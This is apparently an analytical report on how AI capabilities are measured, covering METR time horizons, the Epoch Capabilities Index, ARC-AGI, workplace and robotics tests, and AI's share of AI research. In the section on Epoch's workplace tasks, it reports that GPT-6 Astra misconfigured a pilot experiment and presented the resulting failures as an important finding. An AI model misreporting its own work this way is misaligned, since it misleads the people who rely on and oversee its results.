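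The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks were hard enough to show the limit of the model's ability. Of METR's 228 tasks, 31 were at least eight hours long. People had completed timed attempts at only five of those, and METR estimated the length of the rest. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the length of the longest task as 30 hours. If a model succeeds at most of the long tasks, there are too few failures to determine the upper end of the curve, and a few lucky or unlucky runs can move the estimate by many hours.

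In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later, METR (2026) gave the next model, Claude Mythos 5, 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper bound on the model's ability, but the tasks weren't hard enough to provide one. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, though it sometimes misread nuanced instructions. It also chose poorly among possible measures of success in an open-ended research task. By then METR was relying on other evidence besides test scores, including information from Anthropic, and it judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

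Longer tasks take a lot of human time to build and to time. The human attempts behind the original paper took 2,529 hours in total. Timing three people on each of a hundred 40-hour tasks would take 12,000 hours, even if every attempt succeeded. If the horizon of new models doubles every few months, a set of tasks can become too easy soon after it is introduced.

### One scale for many benchmarks

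The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids the cost of timing people, because it infers how hard a benchmark is from the scores of AI models. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and adapts item response theory, which test designers use to compare students who sat different exams. In simplified form, the predicted score of a model on a benchmark is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

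C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If a benchmark had a difficulty of 140 and an α of 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 would score about 27% and one with a capability of 150 about 73%. METR uses the same kind of curve, but with the logarithm of the time humans take instead of an estimated difficulty.

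Nobody knows these values in advance, so a statistical procedure, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, estimates all of them together from the available scores. A model rates as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark rates as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. These definitions are circular, but the scores still limit the possible values because the benchmarks have models in common. Suppose an old model and a middle one both took an easy benchmark, and the middle model and a new one both took a hard benchmark. The procedure can then compare the old model with the new one through the middle model, even though the old and new models never took the same benchmark.

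The equation uses only the difference between C and D, so adding ten points to every model and every benchmark would not change its result. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. A gain of 15 points is therefore three quarters of the distance between these two models.

Epoch AI found that the best models improved by about 8 points a year on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. The size of the ECI acceleration is uncertain because thin early data make the earlier pace harder to estimate, and Epoch AI advises caution about scores from before 2023.

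Time horizons and the ECI both show a speed-up in 2024, but they are not fully independent evidence. Both rely heavily on problems with definite answers, where reinforcement learning works best. If the new training methods raised performance on such problems more than on other work, both measures would overstate the acceleration in AI's general usefulness. ECI points also have no fixed meaning outside the index, so a rise from 150 to 160 may not reflect the same gain in practical ability as a rise from 130 to 140.

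The measured rise also depends on the mix of benchmarks. The ECI combined 37 of them when Todd wrote about it in 2026, and his best guess was that mathematics drove differences at the top of the scale. Anthropic's internal version probably gives more weight to coding and agent tasks. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast on the ECI since October 2025 as before.

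### Mathematics, with and without an answer key

The largest recent gains are in mathematics. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult problems whose answers a computer can check, the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), a review of forecasts that were mostly far too low. Because scores can rise only six more points, the benchmark is barely useful for comparing the next few models.

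Results from the autumn of 2026 establish that AI can find something new, which a high score on FrontierMath doesn't, because its problems have known answers. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI posted the manuscripts, the work of an unreleased model, on October 6 and withdrew three the next day over a sign error. The 722 manuscripts contained solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), so it made headway on roughly one in eleven. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) found that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

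Lean is a language for writing such code. A proof in Lean spells out every step, and a small, well-tested program checks that each one follows from the rules of logic. This let mathematicians quickly confirm the second result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states that every point where the zeta function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from a well-understood set of exceptions. This tightly limits how far the number of primes below any given value can stray from a standard estimate. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean. After several independent checks, Lean's community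 certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also confirmed a 76,000-line version and the extension to a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as he put it in a remark that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Because a specialist and an AI system produced the proof together, it doesn't measure what Claude can do unaided. OpenAI's single prompts are better evidence of what a model can do unaided. They also suggest that success on open problems was still the exception in October, since the model made no reported progress on about nine in ten.

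Neither measure covers these results. METR can't time a person on a proof that mathematicians had failed to find in over 160 years, and an index built from benchmark scores doesn't include a theorem that needs proving only once. On the performance scale that Morris and colleagues proposed, the results are evidence that AI has reached a very high level in one field, but they provide little evidence about how many other fields it has reached that level in.

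### Work that software cannot score

Software can score METR's original tasks, as it can mathematics, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning works best on tasks of this kind. Kwa and colleagues had already looked for signs that this made the models seem more capable than they were. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the surroundings change during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but improved on both at a similar rate. METR later found that success rates dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

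METR's update of November 20, 2026 adds much longer tasks and tasks that call for judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities needed for AI research are also getting harder to measure. On tasks with checkable answers, the exponential trend continued. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports from coverage in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. With a doubling time of 105 days, Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours would grow to 40 hours in about six months. A horizon of about a working week is therefore close to what the earlier trend implied, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

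Models did much worse on the judgement tasks. In one, they designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

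These tests also illustrate some of the difficulty of measurement. An expert has to read and judge each design, which is slow, and experts can disagree. METR's staff are well placed to judge this work because designing evaluations is part of their job, but they are one small group with their own standards.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the standard charts are seriously misleading about ordinary research work. Naam compared projected 80% time horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google, and found the projections 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam derived the projected horizons from ECI scores rather than METR measurements, so the ratios include any error in the conversion. The companies' tasks also differ from METR's in more than messiness. The exact ratios therefore deserve little weight, but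 METR's warnings about newcomers' hours and automatic scoring give reason to expect a large gap in that direction. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two models at the top of the ECI on Epoch AI's everyday tasks and found that even these fell short of the standard the organisation sets for its own employees.

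## How well do current systems handle tasks unlike their training?

AI systems that are good at what they have practised but slow to learn anything else can get excellent benchmark scores and still do disappointing office work. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. He argued that skill at one task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) quotes his later, simpler description of intelligence as a process and skill as its output.

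AlphaZero needed an enormous amount of practice to reach superhuman skill at chess. Someone who picks up an unfamiliar board game in an evening plays it badly by comparison, but has learned far more efficiently. AI companies now buy skill by commissioning practice tasks for their models, so a high score on such tasks doesn't measure how well a model would handle a job that nobody had prepared it for.

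### Three rounds of puzzles

Chollet designed the 1,000 puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) by hand to test how well a system learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids (*Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

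In one of the public puzzles, the first grid is black with wandering green lines. The second is identical, except that every black area completely enclosed by green is yellow. The test grid is larger and has more loops, some of them open. Solving it takes no language or schooling, only an understanding of inside and outside, which small children have. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorised answers don't help.

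Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which has released two harder versions. The human times and early AI results below come from its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and the latest results from its public table of scores.

| Version | Launched | Time a person needs | Early AI result | Best AI result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 30 seconds | About 20% (2020 competition) | 98.5% |
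| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | About 5 minutes | 24% (2025 competition) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Usually a few minutes | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 100% |

The foundation describes ARC-AGI-3 as 100% solvable by people, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. A typical person would therefore not finish every game.

For years, larger language models did little to raise scores on ARC-AGI-1. The winner of the 2020 competition searched through combinations of hand-written operations, and the best entries of 2024 still solved only a little over half the puzzles. Reasoning models brought the breakthrough. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. This was good evidence that a model could work out a rule it had not memorised.

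High scores on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzle benchmark are weaker evidence of general ability than they may seem, because tiny specialised programs also do fairly well on it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes one that scored 45% with 7 million weights. GPT-3 had 25,000 times as many weights and could hold a conversation, which the smaller program can't do.

ARC-AGI-2 has puzzles that combine several rules. AI Stats' *ARC-AGI-2* lists GPT-5 at 9.9% in August 2025, and There's AI For That's *ARC-AGI-2* lists GPT-5.5 at 85% in April 2026. Some of that gain probably came from practice on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, intentionally or not. When it tested Gemini 3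 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used ARC's number code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code.

Several models from outside the leading three companies have scores that fit this suspicion. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scores 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Skill at the older puzzles evidently doesn't carry over automatically to the newest ones.

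### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or how to win. The player has to work out the goal by experimenting and then reach it, over a series of levels that build on one another.

The score for each level depends on how many actions the AI took (a) compared with a typical successful person (h):

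level score = (h / a)²

An AI that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. AIs get a small bonus for beating people, and later levels count for more. To save money, the foundation stops an AI once it has used five times the human number of actions, so any level it finishes earns at least about 4%. Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% overall, so it finished at most about an eighth of the levels, counted by weight. At launch, the models mostly failed to work out the games at all, and inefficient play was a secondary problem.

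Scores on ARC-AGI-3 then rose extremely fast. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2% for that model in July. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score, and by mid-November Google and Anthropic each had a model above 97%. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and ARC-AGI-3 did so in less than six months.

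ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses. In the standard one, the model can carry forward only the written notes it saves. The other preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. At the maximum reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% with notes and 98.6% with its reasoning preserved. At the low setting the difference was larger, 17.5% against 98.0%. Since the same model was playing the same games, much of what had looked like a limit on reasoning was a limit on memory.

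With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected efficiency to still separate people from AI even after AI could finish the games, and it acknowledges that it was wrong.

Astra cost more per game than people did. Its best run, which scored 99.9%, cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. The foundation paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. At those rates, even a game that only two people in ten could finish cost about $69 per success.

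Practice on the 25 public games can't explain a perfect score, because the private games were deliberately built with different mechanics. Practice on a huge variety of invented games might explain some of it, but outsiders can't check whether it does. ARC Prize does not regard Astra as AGI. The games are small and fully predictable, and each has a fixed goal, even if the player has to discover it. Most jobs have none of these properties.

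### Familiar problems with small changes

Another way to detect memorised skill is to alter a problem that a model can already solve. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues did this by replacing the names and numbers in school-level word problems. The models they tested did worse when only the numbers changed. In another test, the researchers added an irrelevant remark to each problem. One problem asked how many kiwis Oliver had picked over three days and mentioned that five were a bit smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five from the total.

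Adding irrelevant remarks to school maths problems reduced models' accuracy by up to 65 points. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, lost 17.5 points, so reasoning was already reducing the problem in 2024. Models that prove open theorems in 2026 are unlikely to fail a school maths problem because its numbers have changed. That is only an inference from harder problems, and a model that calculates perfectly could still use an irrelevant detail.

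Newer models remain sensitive to small changes in less familiar work. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese report on a simulated robot contest, describes how four leading language models all lost points when the organisers degraded the camera image. In one task, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. After someone added a hint to hold the handles, the model lifted the pot with both hands.

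### What models can't keep

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues tried to break general intelligence into parts in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score AI systems on ten abilities drawn from the psychology of human intelligence, each worth up to ten points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
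|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's total of 57% depends on the decision to weight all ten abilities equally, so it is not a useful measure of how close GPT-5 was to AGI. The individual scores are more informative. The score for on-the-spot reasoning rose from zero to seven points in about two and a half years, and the ARC results suggest that this ability has improved a great deal since. The score for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from one session to the next, did not change.

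High ARC scores don't show that a system can keep learning over a long period. *PotARCin* (2026), which examines whether models can reuse the rules they infer in ARC puzzles, notes that ARC measures learning within a single task from a few examples, not continual learning.

Saved notes, code or past reasoning can make up for some of the missing memory. The jump in Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score suggests how much this can help, as does the robot contest that 新智元 covered. With a record of its earlier actions, Astra put a block into a box in all four layouts the researchers tried. Without the record, it succeeded in two. In the other two, it picked up the block but kept repeating the same failed attempt to place it.

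Both examples involve short tasks. An employee's experience builds up over months, and much of it is hard to write down, such as what irritates a particular client. Saved notes may be enough for that too, but a game that lasts a few minutes provides little evidence either way.

### Work at a real organisation

In a better test, Epoch AI gave models tasks that its employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results against the requirements it sets for people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October the highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

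None of the six models in Hong's November round passed any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%, although the two score about the same on the ECI. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

A model that scores 65% may have met the easy requirements, so the score doesn't mean it can do 65% of the job. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. In another, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart. An employer would expect a new designer to learn from those examples, so this looks like a failure of the kind of learning Chollet had in mind. The November study also found that models preferred their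 own output to better work by people, which must make it harder for them to notice such problems.

No model passed any task, but this is slightly weaker evidence against the models than it seems. Epoch had removed one task, basic chart-making, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops the tasks that models master, only tasks they fail will remain. The study is also small. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the October set had eleven tasks, all from one organisation.

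Results from simulated office work are similar, on a larger scale. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of simulated nine-hour workdays in which responsibilities changed and the agent had to follow company rules. Thirteen of the eighteen models tested completed fewer than 20%.

*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes a user's experience with the same model. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked it to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a games console. There were apparently no public instructions, so the model read the code of two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how the keys and knob behaved, and wrote six playable games on its first attempt. This is a fairly convincing example of handling an unfamiliar task. But when Mollick asked for an enjoyable version of a famously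 hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, the first result was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes after Mollick pointed it out, but didn't detect any of them itself. Mollick wasn't always sure whether the fault lay with the model, a difference in taste or the instructions.

### Robots as a test of transfer

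Language models learn mostly from text, images and computer work, so controlling a body should be among the tasks least familiar to them. In tests published by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, and they could not control a humanoid without a separate, pretrained controller.

In late November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reported much better results in simulation. The robot had 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts, during which it could write notes and code. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, keeping only its notes and code from practice. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Fable 5.2 with 43.

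Results on individual tasks varied widely around the average. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher in 90 episodes, and none put any laundry in the washing machine. Handling limp cloth and objects that are awkward to grip seems to be a separate difficulty from understanding the task.

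Such difficulties can shrink quickly, as a recent robotics test shows. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 量子位, covers a test by the robotics company XDOF in which two-armed robots attempt 16 tasks 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time and its successor, two months later, 41.2%. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which AI systems had failed to do in all 143 earlier attempts.

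Nobody outside OpenAI can be sure how much of this ability transferred from other training. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, notes that OpenAI presented the first Astra as a model for using computers, with demonstrations of 3D modelling. An OpenAI robotics employee then had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. Better spatial reasoning may have carried over from computer use to robotics, but OpenAI has robotics staff and may also have trained the model for such tasks.

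### A missing ability, or many separate weak spots?

One interpretation of these results is that models lack people's general ability to learn from experience on the job. A model without that ability will do poorly on tasks its developer hasn't trained it for. The competing interpretation is that models have many separate weaknesses, rather than one missing ability, and that each improves with better training aimed at it.

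The timing of recent gains suggests that current systems have separate weaknesses. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from a firm that evaluates robot software, found no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026. In the next three months, the leading system's odds of success on them rose 21-fold. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. Models improved at static puzzles, unexplained games and precise robot movements at different times, and none gained the ability to keep learning after release. Leading models are uneven even across the fields where companies train them hardest. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 170 in mathematics and 164 in software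 engineering, a gap equal to about five months of progress at the recent overall rate.

But nearly all of these gains came with a new model, and some came from the heavy task-specific training that Chollet warned about. In *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's designer told Scientific American that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter had seemed to require a sense of force. Robots managed both using only cameras, after people had steered them through each task hundreds of times, but they learned far less efficiently than a person would.

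ARC-AGI-3 is harder to dismiss in this way, and it is strong evidence against the idea that models can't learn anything new for themselves. It leaves open the narrower claim that they learn well within a session but keep little of it afterwards. Epoch's tasks and the score of zero for long-term memory storage both support that claim, though less firmly than a direct test would. Such a test would give an agent and a new employee the same job for three months and compare how much each improved.

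The limitation matters less for skills that thousands of firms need, because a developer can train them into the next model. New models arrive quickly. Nine of the ten highest-ranked systems in Playground's robot index came out within the previous three months. Developers have much less reason to teach a model how one particular office works, and they often lack the data.

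## How much does AI now contribute to AI research?

AI companies have a strong reason to train models for their own work, which includes choosing questions, writing code, running experiments on large numbers of chips and deciding what the results mean. Discussions of AI's help with this work often confuse three quantities: the share of the work that AI does; labour uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up researchers; and the pace of progress, which is how fast AI capabilities rise compared with an earlier period. AI could write nearly all of a company's code without speeding up its researchers much if they spend most of their time on other things. Even a large uplift raises the pace of progress by much less, because researchers still have to wait for their experiments to run.

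### Programs with a score

The clearest early results come from problems where a computer can measure the improvement. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system for such problems. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that runs and scores any version of the program. In each round, the system puts a few earlier versions into a prompt, and Gemini language models propose changes to the code, with a fast model supplying many ideas and a slower, stronger one supplying fewer but better ideas. The system then runs and scores the new versions, and stores the promising ones with their scores for use in later rounds.

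AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method needs. It also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. A third result bears directly on self-improvement. AlphaEvolve, which itself uses Gemini models, sped up an operation used in training new ones by 23%, which cut their total training time by 1%.

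A saving of 1% is small for this industry. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher's analysis of labour uplift at Anthropic, puts the current growth in compute at a factor of three a year, which adds 1% in a little over three days. AlphaEvolve also needs a score it can compute thousands of times. Many ideas for training a better model have no such score, because testing them properly takes an expensive training run, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one.

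### Developers with and without AI

Most programming has no such score either, so METR measured how long people took. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for about five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and the researchers randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%.

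These developers knew their code extremely well, and their projects were large and had many unwritten standards, so AI had less to contribute than it would have for a newcomer. The models also dated from early 2025. The finding about self-assessment remains more relevant than the slowdown itself, because much of the later evidence on uplift consists of people saying how much faster they feel.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the ten developers who returned from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, although the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

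METR considers these results unreliable, partly because many developers didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for that reason. Other developers declined to take part, and one participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. The experiment therefore lost many of the people and tasks that AI helped most, and METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also made recruitment harder, and developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long any one task had taken.

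In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants estimated that AI tools had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR expects speed to rise more than value. The participants also estimated in retrospect that the tools had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. This mismatch is a reason to discount such estimates, although the survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so the results don't contradict each other.

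### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* quotes the company's view that Claude's code was somewhat worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly as good by the middle of 2026.

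In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated Claude's role in research as a whole, not just coding. It found that Claude led 26% of research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This is about half the level at which the RAND report by Sarma and colleagues suggested that planners should reconsider their assumptions, though leading work under supervision is less than automating it. The estimate also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which could easily be too high, since Hong's November study found that models prefer their own output to better work by people.

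Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement. Researchers showed Claude the record of a real research session up to just before the person took a wrong turn, and compared Claude's choice of next step with the person's. Claude Opus 4.5 made the better choice 51% of the time in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and BeInCrypto. The improvement is more informative than the 64% itself, because the test uses only moments when a person is known to have chosen badly. Anthropic cautions that Claude has not shown the research taste to decide which problems matter most.

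OpenAI announced in September that it had met its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that in October agents working alone completed only 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks people gave them, up from 23% in March. They still needed help with more than half of these tasks, so "under human direction" is an important qualification in the September definition.

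The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the part of the system that runs finished models. The change since March is also hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. The success rate overstates the improvement if they have learned to avoid tasks that agents fail, and understates it if they have started handing over harder ones.

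OpenAI's use of agents has risen even faster than the agents' success. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August, as Fortune (2026) reported, and $2,400 by October. The Rundown AI points out that these amounts are based on OpenAI's public prices, not on what the company pays to run the models. They measure how much researchers use AI, not how much they gain from it. OpenAI says the overall pace of progress probably won't increase as fast as these figures, and that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

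Google DeepMind said in October that AI wrote most of the company's production code but had not significantly sped up its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. When a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, the company credited extra compute and organisational investment.

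In late November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the term here covers AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, which is looser than a closed loop without people. His claim doesn't imply that progress has sped up, since AI could be a major factor in progress that would otherwise have slowed. An interview is also weaker evidence than a measured index, and Google has published no later measurement that shows an acceleration.

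### From lines of code to research

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Tokenfeed reports that Anthropic considers this figure almost certainly an overstatement of the real gain, and that it also thinks the fourfold estimate from a survey of 130 employees is somewhat too high.

Even a fourfold increase would be a very strong claim if it means labour uplift. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, explains that Anthropic would then have to be indifferent between having its AI and having staff who get no AI help but do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, reading and thinking. Redwood Research thought this very unlikely.

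Thomas Kwa tried to work out the uplift from the code itself. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that AI helps with nothing else. A standard economic formula then gives:

U = M^β

Here U is the labour uplift, M is the factor by which code output has grown, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

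The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. Kwa also tried more general equations, in which σ measures how easily one can replace the other and g is the speed-up per hour of coding:

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

U = [β · g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

The parameter σ measures how easily coding and other work can replace each other. When it is low, more of one is of little use without more of the other. The simple formula is the case where σ approaches 1. The table gives Kwa's results for an eightfold increase in code. The last column applies the same equations to a 45-fold increase, because Anthropic reported in a securities filing that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times its 2024 level.

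| σ | Coding speed-up per hour, 8× code | Labour uplift, 8× code | Labour uplift, 45× code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 2.75 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 2.83 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 2.91 | 12.2 |

With eight times the code, the uplift hardly depends on σ. If other work is the bottleneck, researchers will have moved time away from coding, so they must be coding extremely fast to produce that much, which frees a lot of time for the other work. If code can replace other work, they will have moved time into coding, and a smaller speed-up explains the same output. The two effects almost cancel when M is near 7.4, but not at 45, where the same method gives only a range of about 4 to 12 for the uplift. The filing also uses a different baseline from the earlier figure, so code output probably didn't grow more than fivefold in a single quarter.

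These figures treat a line of AI code as equal to a line of human code. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4, and Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. That lower estimate also assumes that AI speeds up routine code more than important code. People also use AI to write things they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's colleagues at METR, for example, made a web page for watching their agents and redid all of a project's statistics for one minor check. After allowing for these problems, Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

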